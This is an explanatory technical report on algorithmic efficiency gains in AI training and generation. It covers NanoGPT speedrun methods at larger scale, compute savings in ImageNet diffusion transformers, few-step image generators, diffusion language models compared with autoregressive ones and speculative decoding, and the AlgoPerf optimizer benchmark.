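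Better data probably matters more here than in the speedrun, because nanochat trains on educational web pages and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. The same data might help less with lowering the loss on ordinary web text.

### From small models to large ones

Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, so at least some of them work in larger models. Jordan tested this directly by applying the contest's October 2024 methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Training cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold saving. The same methods had cut the small model's training time by a factor of 3.4 to 3.8, so roughly 70% of the gain, on a log scale, carried over to the larger model. The comparison is loose because the larger model's figure is based on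 a test score and the small model's on loss.

Gundlach also finds similar, though slightly smaller, gains in the contest's track for 350-million-parameter models and in a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters. Developers have used Muon to train much larger models, the Chinese Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This shows that they thought it worth using, but not how much compute it saved them. In Ma's experiments, the fastest optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew.

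All these tests were run at a far smaller scale than the largest models. The three-minute record used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the largest recent runs have used more than 100 million times as much. Jordan expects some of the methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on how extreme its output scores can be. Other methods help only with the contest's test. One 2026 record came from ruling out impossible next tokens when measuring the loss, which saved 0.4% of the time without improving the training.

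The records also don't show how many ideas failed. Over one Christmas break, an entrant tried about 30 ideas, and only one worked, a new form of attention that cut the training time by 3.1%. Someone who tries the contest's methods on another kind of model starts with a list of methods that won, but only at one model size, on one dataset and at one level of loss.

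## Training comparisons in image generation

Researchers who build image generators, like entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, try to reach a fixed score with less training, but they publish in separate papers, each with its own baseline. Most use the same task of generating 256 × 256 pictures of a requested ImageNet class. One method from 2025 needs 63 times fewer training steps than a model published 18 months earlier. How much compute it really saves depends on how researchers score the pictures and whether they count the compute used by other networks that the method relies on.

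### How a diffusion transformer learns

The usual baseline is DiT (Peebles and Xie, 2022, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*), a diffusion model built from a Transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. A pretrained autoencoder first compresses the 196,608 colour values of each picture into a latent, a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. DiT then cuts this grid into 2 × 2 patches, which gives 256 tokens.

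At each training step, the software picks a random noise level t between 0 and 1 for every picture and mixes the latent z with random noise ε. SiT, a later version of DiT, uses the simplest mixture:

z_t = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the class label. DiT learns to predict the noise, ε, while SiT learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. The loss is the mean squared error of the prediction. Generation typically takes 250 denoising steps, and then the autoencoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

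Peebles and Xie estimate training compute as

3 × operations per prediction × pictures per step × number of steps

The factor of 3 is there because learning from an error takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction. As with classifiers, a developer can reduce compute by using fewer operations per prediction or by training on fewer pictures. The largest model, DiT-XL/2, uses 118.6 billion operations per prediction and trained for 7 million steps of 256 pictures, or 1,400 epochs. That comes to 6.4 × 10^20 operations. Peebles and Xie seem to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, because a later paper reports twice as many operations for a network of the same size. Counting them separately gives about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, somewhat more than the largest GPT-2 used.

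After those 7 million steps, DiT-XL/2 had an FID of 9.6. *SiT* (Ma, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) got 8.3 with the same network and compute by changing the prediction target, the way noise is mixed in and the sampling method. A simple formula converts one kind of prediction into the other, so SiT's target contains no extra information, but it seems to be easier to learn.

Both scores are for pictures made without guidance. With guidance, the model makes each prediction twice, once with the class label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

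guided = without label + s × (with label − without label)

With s = 1.5, the FID of DiT-XL/2 falls from 9.6 to 2.3 with no further training.

### Cheaper predictions

ADM, a 2021 diffusion model that works directly on pixels, uses 1,120 billion operations per prediction, nine times as many as DiT-XL/2, which works on latents. After a similar number of training steps, DiT-XL/2 also scored better with guidance (2.55 against 4.59, where lower is better). Most of the saving in operations came from latents rather than the Transformer, since LDM-4, an older convolutional model that also uses latents, needs only 104 billion. According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents.

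Some latents are also easier to learn than others. Developers train a standard autoencoder to reproduce pictures, which doesn't guarantee that another network can easily model its latents. INVAE, a newer autoencoder, produces latents that reflect more of what a picture shows. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025) reports that a small model with INVAE reached an FID of 10.6 after 400,000 steps, compared with 15.2 for a similar model with the standard autoencoder. Both models process 256 tokens, so each prediction takes about the same compute and the gain comes from faster learning.

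Processing fewer tokens saves compute. With 4 × 4 patches, DiT-XL has 64 tokens and needs 29 billion operations per prediction, but it loses fine detail. Peebles and Xie found that once training exceeds about 10^19 operations, the version with 2 × 2 patches does better for the same compute.

*Multi-Patch Global-to-Local Transformer Architecture For Efficient Flow Matching and Diffusion Model* (Dao and Metaxas, 2026) uses both patch sizes in one network, MPDiT. In the largest version, the first 22 layers process 64 coarse tokens to capture the image's overall structure, and the last 6 process 256 fine tokens to add detail. This halves the operations per prediction. After 240 epochs, MPDiT-XL had an FID of 7.4, better than DiT's 9.6 after 1,400. With 17% of the epochs and half the compute per epoch, it used 8.6% of DiT's training compute, a 12-fold reduction. After 80 epochs, with 2.9% of DiT's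 compute, its FID was 9.9, slightly worse than DiT's. Matching DiT's FID therefore takes between 12 and 35 times less compute.

The coarse patches explain only part of this. Dao and Metaxas also represented each class label with 16 tokens and changed how the network receives the noise level. In a smaller model, these two changes lowered the FID after 80 epochs from 35.3 to 24.5, which means the model can learn from fewer pictures. Adding coarse patches then reduced the compute needed per picture, cutting the operations per prediction by a third, and left the FID almost unchanged at 24.7.

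Token routing keeps the fine patches but lets most of them skip the middle of the network. In SPRINT, the version that Bhanded used, the first two and last two layers process every token, and the eight layers between them process only a quarter. Before the last two layers, the network merges the middle layers' output with the early layers' output, which restores the skipped tokens. This design roughly halves the number of operations. Adding SPRINT lowered the FID from 10.6 to 4.6 after the same number of steps, and each step should also have used less compute. Bhanded suggests that routing removes redundant work and helps information flow through the network, but does not test this explanation.

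Simply hiding tokens works much less well. Dao and Metaxas report that MaskDiT, which hides some tokens and reconstructs them later, had an FID of around 100 when it hid 75% of them, compared with about 40 for a DiT with coarse patches that processes a similar number of tokens. They argue that hiding so many tokens leaves the model with too little of each picture to learn how its parts fit together.

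### Features from a vision encoder

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, argue that diffusion models learn slowly because they have to discover for themselves which features describe the content of a picture. Vision encoders such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, already produce good features. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, gives the clean picture to DINOv2 and the noisy latent to the diffusion model. It then trains the diffusion model to make its own features at an early layer resemble DINOv2's, patch by patch:

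loss = prediction error − λ × average similarity

The weight λ is usually 0.5. The finished model generates pictures without DINOv2.

Several results support this explanation. SiT's features grow more like DINOv2's as it trains, but remain far from them even after 7 million steps. Aligning with better encoders also tends to produce better generators. After 400,000 steps, a medium-sized SiT had an FID of 18.8 on its own, 12.5 with an older encoder called MAE and about 10 with DINOv2. Aligning layer 8 worked better than aligning layer 16, perhaps because the later layers are needed for fine detail.

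With REPA, SiT-XL/2 reached an FID of 7.9 in 400,000 steps, better than it did without REPA after 7 million, so REPA reduced the steps needed by a factor of at least 17.5. For DiT-XL/2, the factor was about 8, because it took 850,000 steps with REPA to match its score after 7 million without it. The benefit grows with model size. After 400,000 steps, FID was 26% lower with REPA than without it in a SiT with 130 million parameters, and 54% lower in one with 675 million.

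Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (REG). They add noise to DINOv2's summary of the whole picture and give it to the diffusion model as an extra token. The model learns to remove the noise from the summary and the picture together. When it generates a new picture, it also generates a summary, which helps keep the picture coherent. The extra token adds less than 0.5% to the number of operations. In a small model with REPA, adding DINOv2's summary lowered the FID from 24.4 to 15.2, while an extra token without DINOv2's information lowered it only to 23.3.

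The newest method, SSR, also has the model generate a compressed map of DINOv2's features for each part of the picture, and gives every layer direct access to the summary. Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image–Semantic Diffusion Transformers*, compare it with the earlier methods. These are the FIDs of the largest models, without guidance:

| Training steps | SiT | REPA | REG | SSR |
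|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | – | 18.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | – | 11.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 400,000 | 17.2 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | – | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 million | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| 4 million | – | 5.9 | 1.8 | – |
| 7 million | 8.3 | – | – | – |

REG matched SiT's final score after about 110,000 training steps and REPA's after about 170,000, which gives the published savings of 63-fold and 23-fold. SSR beat SiT's final score after 70,000 steps, a 100-fold saving, but its saving over REG in reaching a score of 1.8 was only twofold. In a smaller model, SSR slightly beat REG's score using 64 device-hours instead of 114, so it saved time as well as steps. Lai and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

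### Combining the methods

Bhanded's SR-DiT combines REG, INVAE, token routing and several smaller changes in a model with 140 million parameters. Each row below adds one change to the row above, and all scores are for models trained for 400,000 steps. KDD is an alternative to FID that uses features from DINOv2, and as with FID, lower scores are better.

| Change | FID | KDD |
|---|---|---|
| REG with INVAE | 10.56 | 0.586 |
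| Token routing | 4.58 | 0.385 |
| RMSNorm | 4.56 | 0.381 |
| Rotary position encoding | 4.09 | 0.368 |
| Normalization inside attention | 4.02 | 0.364 |
| Reuse of first-layer values in attention | 3.64 | 0.353 |
| Extra loss that pushes predictions for different pictures apart | 3.61 | 0.319 |
| More training on noisier latents | 3.56 | 0.336 |
| Equal numbers of each class when testing | 3.49 | 0.332 |

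The final FID is close to the 3.4 that REG reached in the same number of steps with a model almost five times as large. Training took 80 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips.

Bhanded attributes the result to "strong synergies", but tested the changes in only one order, so the table can't show whether two of them achieve more together than separately. The evidence that some methods don't combine well is more direct. An activation function called ReLU² lowered the FID from 4.02 to 3.81 by itself, but brought no benefit once the model also reused first-layer values. With that change, the ordinary activation did better, at 3.64. A method that spreads out the model's features made almost no difference on top of REG, probably because DINOv2's features were already varied enough.

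Some methods from language models didn't help. SwiGLU, which gave a small gain in the MIT ablations, slowed training and left the FID about the same. Muon, the optimizer that greatly sped up training in the NanoGPT contest, produced an FID of 48.7, compared with 4.1 for Adam. A score this poor may reflect unsuitable settings as much as a problem with Muon in image generation.

Another combination shows how much two large gains can overlap. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. In *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from language models, which they call DAR, that lets each layer set how much weight to give each earlier layer's output. DAR matched SiT with 8.75 times fewer training steps and without a vision encoder. If this gain multiplied with REPA's, the two methods together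 would need about 150 times fewer steps than SiT. But adding DAR to REPA only about halved the steps needed early in training.

### Baselines, scores and guidance

Many of these comparisons use a weak baseline. Peebles and Xie took most of DiT's training settings from ADM and did not tune the learning rate. With better settings, DiT might have reached the same FID much sooner, and some of the savings reported later would disappear. The baseline's score also varies with the sampling method. Xu and colleagues report an FID of 8.6 for SiT with random sampling and 9.7 with deterministic sampling, while other papers give 8.3.

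The target matters even more because FID improves very slowly late in training. REPA took 3 million steps to go from 6.4 to 5.9, so a method that reaches 5.9 before its own progress slows can save millions of steps. REG needs 23 times fewer steps than REPA to reach 5.9, but only two to four times fewer to reach 7.9, which REPA reached after 400,000 steps.

Guidance reduces the savings further, and it matters in practice because it makes the pictures much better:

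| Comparison | Fewer steps without guidance | Fewer steps with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| REPA against SiT | 17.5× | 7× |
| REG against SiT | 63× | 17.5× |
| REG against REPA | 23× | 1.7× |

The last row compares REPA's guided FID of 1.42 after 800 epochs with REG's 1.40 after 480. But guided scores also depend on how carefully researchers choose the guidance settings. REPA's final model scores 1.80 with ordinary guidance and 1.42 when guidance applies only at certain noise levels. Lai and colleagues tried seven settings on one small SSR model and got FIDs from 3.9 to 6.9.

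Researchers can also lower the FID without making a better model. For example, the last row of SR-DiT's table changes only the test, by generating the same number of pictures for each class. The FID can also improve while a model's pictures become less varied. As SR-DiT's FID fell from 10.6 to 3.5, its recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures a model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Bhanded prefers KDD, citing research that found it matched human judgements best. But KDD relies on DINOv2, so it may favour models that learned to imitate DINOv2's features.

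### The uncounted encoder

The savings from REPA, REG and SSR exclude the compute used to train the teacher, DINOv2, as is usual in distillation. But DINOv2 can't generate images itself, so a generator that learns from it can still surpass all earlier generators, as REG did.

Whether to count the compute used to train the encoder depends on how many generators share it. Suppose that training an encoder takes ten times as much compute as training SiT, and that each generator built with it takes 17.5 times less compute than SiT. Each generator then saves 94% of SiT's training compute, so it takes 11 generators to save more compute than the encoder used. With a 63-fold reduction it would still take 11, because the saving per generator would rise only to 98%. A developer who can download DINOv2 for free saves compute from the first generator, but the field as a whole would save compute only from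 the eleventh.

Running the encoder also takes compute. The version of DINOv2 that these methods usually use is about the size of the smaller SiT, which needs 23 billion operations per prediction. By a rough count, running the encoder once per picture adds 6% to the compute needed to train SiT-XL/2 and a third to the compute needed to train the smaller SiT. Developers can avoid most of this by storing the features and reusing them. SR-DiT involves further hidden compute, because INVAE also had to learn its more useful latents from a vision encoder.

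### Implied halving times

These papers don't report yearly rates, but their savings and publication dates imply a halving time for the compute needed. MPDiT appeared in March 2026, 39 months after DiT (December 2022). Its 12-fold saving is about 3.5 halvings, or one every 11 months. REG appeared in July 2025, 18 months after SiT (January 2024). Its 63-fold saving is six halvings, or one every 3 months. Over five years, a halving time of 11 months gives a 44-fold gain, and one of 3 months gives a millionfold gain.

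| Comparison | Vision encoder | Saving | Months apart | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, MPDiT | Neither | 12× compute | 39 | 11 months |
| SiT, DAR | Neither | 8.75× steps | 28 | 9 months |
| DiT, SR-DiT | Newer only | 360× compute | 36 | 4 months |
| SiT, REG | Newer only | 63× steps | 18 | 3 months |
| SiT, REG with guidance | Newer only | 17.5× steps | 18 | 4 months |
| REPA, REG | Both | 23× steps | 9 | 2 months |
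| REPA, REG with guidance | Both | 1.7× steps | 9 | 12 months |
| REG, SSR | Both | 2× steps | 16 | 16 months |

The figure for SR-DiT is rough. After 100,000 training steps, SR-DiT had an FID of 9.2, better than DiT-XL/2's after 7 million. If both used the same number of images per step, it needed one-seventieth as many images. A model of its size also uses about a fifth as many operations per prediction as DiT-XL/2, even without token routing.

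Much of the spread in halving times depends on which of the compared models use a vision encoder. If only the newer model uses one, the halving time is 3 or 4 months, because the whole one-time benefit of DINOv2 is counted as progress over a short period. If neither model uses an encoder, the halving time is 9 to 11 months. If both use one, it ranges from 2 to 16 months, depending on the target and on guidance.

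This range includes both the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers and the 7.5 months that Ho and colleagues found for language models, so the image-generation results are consistent with either rate. They provide little evidence on whether a rate from one kind of model predicts the rate in another. The two comparisons without encoders give figures close to the 9 months from the statistical fit for classifiers, but both come from researchers presenting a new method, who had reason to publish only if the saving was large.

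All of these rates come from models trained on ImageNet, with far less compute than the largest language models use. Yu and colleagues report that REPA also improves the generation of pictures from text, but Bhanded and Dao and Metaxas leave that task to future work. The rate for commercial systems, which train on much larger collections of captioned pictures, could be quite different.

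## Generating with fewer steps, in images and in text

A diffusion model also uses compute every time it generates a picture, roughly the compute for one denoising step multiplied by the number of steps. DiT-XL/2, the baseline in many of the training comparisons, uses 118.6 billion operations per prediction. With 250 steps and two predictions per step for guidance, one picture takes about 59 trillion operations. Generating 11 million pictures this way takes as much compute as training the model did. The decoder that turns the finished latent into a picture runs only once, so it adds very little to the total compute at 250 steps but can be a large share of it at one step.

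### From a thousand steps to four

At each noise level t, the network estimates a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move. The sampler takes a step in that direction and runs the network again. Large steps cause errors because the path from noise to picture is usually curved. Suppose, in one dimension, that the true velocity at noise level t is 2t, so the path from t = 1 (noise) to t = 0 (picture) covers a distance of 1. A single step uses the starting velocity, 2, for the whole path and covers a distance of 2. Four equal steps cover 1.25, and 250 steps cover 1.004.

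DDPM, an influential diffusion model from 2020, took 1,000 steps. That year, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced DDIM, a sampler that can generate without adding fresh noise along the way. It produced good pictures 10 to 50 times faster with the same training procedure. Later solvers follow the curve more accurately. According to *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), a model called EDM reaches an FID of 1.96 on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection in 18 steps, and 2.36 on 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures with 79 network evaluations. (EDM's solver runs the network twice in every step but the last, so 18 steps take 35 evaluations.)

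Step distillation reduces the number of steps further. *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (Salimans and Ho, 2022) introduced a method in which a student model is trained to reach in one step the point its teacher reaches in two. The student then becomes the next teacher, so each round halves the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, eleven rounds reduced the steps from 8,192 to 4. Quality stayed close to the best down to 4 or 8 steps and fell faster at 2 or 1, while DDIM's quality fell sharply below 128 steps. Getting down to 4 steps took about as much compute as training the original model, or less.

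Distillation can now take much less compute than training the teacher. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) starts from a SiT-XL/2 model trained with REPA and uses 60,000 further training steps of 1,024 images each. That is about 61 million images, compared with about a billion in REPA's longest run. The saving in compute is proportionally smaller, because distillation runs more than one network on each image.

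### One step, trained from scratch

Consistency models, introduced in 2023, learn to predict the same end point from every point on a path, so they can go from pure noise to that end point in one evaluation. They can be trained with or without a teacher. One distilled version scored 2.97 on 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures with a single evaluation, slightly worse than EDM's 2.36 with 79. But training can be unstable, and developers have to tighten the requirement that predictions match gradually.

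Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, avoid both the teacher and the gradual schedule. Their network, MeanFlow, learns the average velocity u between two times r and t instead of the velocity v at one moment. Computing u directly would require following the whole path. But the distance covered is (t − r)·u, and differentiating it with respect to t gives a formula that needs only the velocity at time t:

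u = v − (t − r)·du/dt

Each training step then works as follows:

1. As in SiT's training, the software mixes a latent z with noise ε at time t, which gives a velocity of ε − z. It also picks a second time, r.
2. It runs the network to get the current estimate of u, and calculates how fast that estimate changes along the path.
3. It puts the velocity and this rate of change into the formula and moves the network's estimate towards the result.

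In the one-dimensional example, the average velocity between 0 and t is t, which changes at a rate of 1. The formula gives 2t − t × 1 = t, which matches the average velocity. To generate a picture, the trained model subtracts u for the whole interval from pure noise. In the example, this step would cover exactly the right distance. The extra calculation adds less than 20% to training time. Geng and colleagues also build guidance into the training target, so the model doesn't need a second prediction when it generates.

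MeanFlow achieved an FID of 3.43 on 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures, far better than an earlier one-step model's 10.6, and other models soon improved on it. Most of the figures below come from SBM's developers, Unneberg, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation*. W-Flow's FID comes from its developers, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*.

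| Model | Evaluations per picture | FID | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 with guidance | 500 | 2.06 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| DiT^DH-XL, using DINOv2-based latents | 100 | 1.13 | – |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 | – |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 1.72 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
| SBM-XL, using DINOv2-based latents | 1 | 1.61 | 0.8 × 10^21 |
| Drifting, trained with a vision encoder | 1 | 1.54 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
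| W-Flow, trained with a vision encoder | 1 | 1.29 | 3.7 × 10^21 |

Some of the saving in generation requires more training. W-Flow used almost three times as much training compute as SiT. If one evaluation takes about the same compute in both models, W-Flow saves enough in generation to offset its extra training after about 20 million pictures. SBM-XL needed less training compute than SiT, but its figure leaves out the compute used to train DINOv2.

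FID no longer separates these models well. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, point out that real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, worse than several of the generators, although people can still easily tell the generated pictures from real ones. They got a one-step model's score down to 0.72 by training it directly on FID. They propose a new score, averaged over six feature networks and scaled so that the real photographs get 1. On this measure, SBM-XL scores 6.2 and Drifting 10.5. Multi-step models also fall well short of the photographs, so one-step generation isn't the only cause of the gap.

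Comparing one model with itself at different step counts is a cleaner test. In *Isthmus* (2026), a MeanFlow model that fills in missing parts of face photographs has 40% higher squared error with one step than with 64. Changing how training picks pairs of times cuts the difference to 11%. SBM-XL also loses a little quality when it generates pictures from text. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match the prompt, it scores 0.856, 0.03 to 0.04 below models that use 200 evaluations. Those models take 140 and 470 times as much compute per picture, though they also make larger pictures.

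Going from 1,000 steps to one took about six years, or one halving every seven months on average. That trend has to stop, because a model can't generate in less than one step. Any further efficiency gains must come from using less compute per step.

### Writing many tokens at once

An autoregressive language model makes one pass through the network for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes. It has no denoising steps to remove, so developers have to build a different kind of language model to benefit from the methods that sped up image generators.

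*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common design, masked diffusion. During training, the network learns to fill in a random share of a text's tokens, which are hidden from it. To write, the model starts with a row of masks, predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. Another design starts from random tokens instead of masks, so the model can change any token at any step. For long texts, most models finish one block of tokens before starting the next.

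Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually direct comparison between diffusion and autoregressive text generation, because DiffusionGemma started as Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for any token. Google DeepMind retrained it to write blocks of 256 tokens by diffusion. The retraining used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training. DiffusionGemma finishes a block in about 12 passes on average, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. It can still write one token at a time, which helps separate the effect of retraining from the effect of writing in parallel.

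| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 204 | 204 | 1,479 |

On one H100 chip with a single user, DiffusionGemma is about 7 times as fast as Gemma 4. Quality hardly changes on easy school problems but falls by 19 points on competition mathematics. The same network recovers 15 of those points when it writes one token at a time, so writing in parallel seems to cause most of the loss there. In programming, retraining causes more of the loss than writing in parallel does. DiffusionGemma's answers are also shorter when it writes in parallel, averaging about 4,000 tokens compared with 5,200 when it writes one at a time,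 and the shorter reasoning may account for some of the loss.

DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4 for a single user even though, by a rough count, it does 13 times as many operations per token, since each pass processes all 256 positions but yields only about 20 finished tokens. An autoregressive model such as Gemma 4, when serving one user, spends most of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, which sits partly idle. A pass over 256 tokens uses that idle capacity and takes only about three times as long as a pass over one. Once about 32 people use the same chip, it has little idle capacity left, and Gemma 4 produces more text in total.

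Other speed figures are harder to compare. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reportedly generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, but *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such figures come from the developers and use different hardware and baselines. Google DeepMind measured Mercury 2 at 600 tokens per second through its public service. The survey also notes a drawback for chat, which is that a diffusion model needs several steps before any readable text appears, while an autoregressive model can show its first word at once.

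Diffusion models may also be less efficient to train. Kuleshov and colleagues cite an estimate that they need 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same perplexity, though later work has improved on this. Starting from an autoregressive model, as Google DeepMind did, avoids much of the extra compute.

### New York and Los Angeles

Suppose the next two words of a text are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that predicts both words in the same step correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each for the second. But if it draws the two words independently, it writes "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" a quarter of the time each, so half its outputs are wrong. An autoregressive model that has written "New" would give "York" a probability of 1.

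The error compounds over longer texts. If a model fills in ten such names in one step, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that even a model that predicts each word perfectly has an error equal to the dependence between the words it draws together. For one city name, that error is one bit, the information needed to choose between two cities. *ParallelBench* (2025) likewise concludes that no model that draws tokens independently can overcome the limit set by the dependence between them, whatever its design.

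A bigger network wouldn't solve this. In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the same network produces mixtures such as "San York" when it writes in parallel and correct names when it writes one token at a time. But *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the problem comes from the training objective as well as from independence. Standard training teaches a model the true probability of each word. If training instead led it to put nearly all the probability on "New" and "York", it could draw them independently and almost never make a mistake, but it would also almost never write "Los Angeles".

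One-step image generators largely avoid the problem because their randomness comes from the starting noise. One noise pattern leads to a picture of a cat and another to one of a dog, and the network computes every part of the picture from the same pattern. In masked diffusion, the starting row of masks is always the same and the randomness enters separately at each word, so nothing ensures that the words fit the same city.

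### Remedies for mismatched words

The most common remedy is to keep only predictions that the model is confident about. DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy, a measure of uncertainty, until the total passes 0.1. It replaces the rest with random tokens and tries again. In the example, each word has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so the first one accepted already exceeds the limit. If that word is "New", the next pass can predict "York" with near certainty. The sampler needs two passes for the name, but it can accept many predictable words elsewhere in the same passes. When the output is mostly a fixed format or a copy of the prompt, two or three passes can be enough for the whole block.

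Other methods let the model correct its mistakes. Remasking hides some of the finished tokens again so the model can rewrite them with more context. On MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human writing, a remasking model scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and an autoregressive model scored 0.76. The improvement from remasking requires more steps, which diffusion was supposed to save.

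A third approach feeds the model's uncertain predictions back into the next step as a weighted mixture of words instead of a single word. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows an example where this makes "Harry Potter" more likely and "Harry Wars" less likely. DiffusionGemma uses similar feedback.

Google DeepMind's largest measured improvement came from a second stage of training that combines step distillation with reinforcement learning. It raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, and the average score on two hard tests by 10 points. It also made the model much more certain of its predictions, so the sampler could accept more of them at once. Google DeepMind trained for both goals together, so the fourfold gain doesn't show the effect of distillation alone. Before this stage, the model often started repeating itself when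 limited to 48 steps per block.

### Speculative decoding

Autoregressive models can also use idle capacity, through speculative decoding. A small, fast "drafter" model proposes the next few tokens, typically eight, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can process them in parallel because it already has the whole draft. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies its own token there, and the drafter continues from that point. With the right acceptance rule, the final text has exactly the same probabilities as text that the large model wrote alone. A drafter that proposes "New Angeles" therefore wastes some computation, but the large model rejects the error.

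With eight-token drafts, a good system produces 3 to 6 tokens per pass. The speedup can be much smaller, because drafting takes time and checking a draft takes longer than an ordinary pass. In Google DeepMind's tests, speculative decoding raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second, a factor of 1.5. DiffusionGemma was still almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, but speculative decoding doesn't reduce Gemma 4's quality. Longer drafts help less and less, because the large model is more likely to reject tokens near the end of a draft.

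Some developers combine diffusion with autoregressive generation. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a family of models from Nvidia that can write one token at a time, write by diffusion, or draft and check their own text. The version with 8 billion parameters produces 6 times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size, with comparable accuracy and 4 times the throughput. Diffusion alone may not account for much of that gain, since Google DeepMind got only 1.8 tokens per pass when it tested the 14-billion-parameter version in diffusion mode. Nvidia estimates that with an ideal sampler, diffusion could produce up to 76.5% more tokens per pass than drafting and checking, but nobody has built that sampler. *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) also combines the two approaches, by making each token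 in a diffusion model depend on the tokens recovered before it.

### What carried over to text

Both the principle of doing more in each pass and some of the algorithms have carried over from images to text. Kuleshov and colleagues trace several methods for speeding up text diffusion to progressive distillation, and researchers have also adapted consistency distillation and guidance. None of these methods reduces the number of passes in an ordinary autoregressive model, but speculative decoding serves the same purpose there with a different algorithm.

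Generating with fewer steps has produced a smaller gain in text than in images. W-Flow generates images about 100 times faster than multi-step models with a similar FID by using fewer operations. DiffusionGemma is 7 times faster than Gemma 4 for a single user, but it scores lower and uses more operations, so its algorithmic efficiency is worse. The fourfold gain from DiffusionGemma's second training stage is more comparable to step distillation in images, because it is measured against the same diffusion model before that stage and each pass uses about the same compute.

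Text diffusion might still gain more if it worked on continuous vectors, as image diffusion does, instead of on separate words. Kuleshov and colleagues say this would make it easier to use the few-step samplers developed for images, but researchers are still working out how well continuous text diffusion models scale.

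## Testing one technique on several kinds of model

Step distillation and guidance moved from image generators to text diffusion, but the researchers who adapted them also made many other changes. AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a controlled test of whether a technique transfers. Entrants submit one training algorithm, and the organisers run it on image classifiers, speech recognition models, a translation model and several other networks.

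### Why AlgoPerf fixes everything else

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that fixes the network, the data, the hardware and a target score for each task. Entrants may change only the rule for updating parameters, its settings, the order of the training examples and the batch size. The original eight tasks use two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and a vision Transformer), two speech recognizers, a translation model, a network that reconstructs MRI scans, one that predicts clicks on advertisements and one that predicts properties of molecules. An entry's score depends on how long it takes to reach each target compared with the fastest entry, and a missed target counts as infinite time. Because AlgoPerf measures time rather than operations, an optimizer gains nothing from taking fewer steps if each step takes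 proportionally longer.

Small changes to a network can reverse the ranking of two optimizers. Dahl and colleagues trained a classifier on small pictures with AdamW and with Nesterov momentum, a variant of SGD. Nesterov's error was 3.8% and AdamW's was 4.1%. When they made the filters in one block move across the picture one pixel at a time instead of two, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Starting with a low learning rate for the first 1,000 steps brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%. A comparison on one network could therefore favour either optimizer, depending on a detail that few people would think to report.

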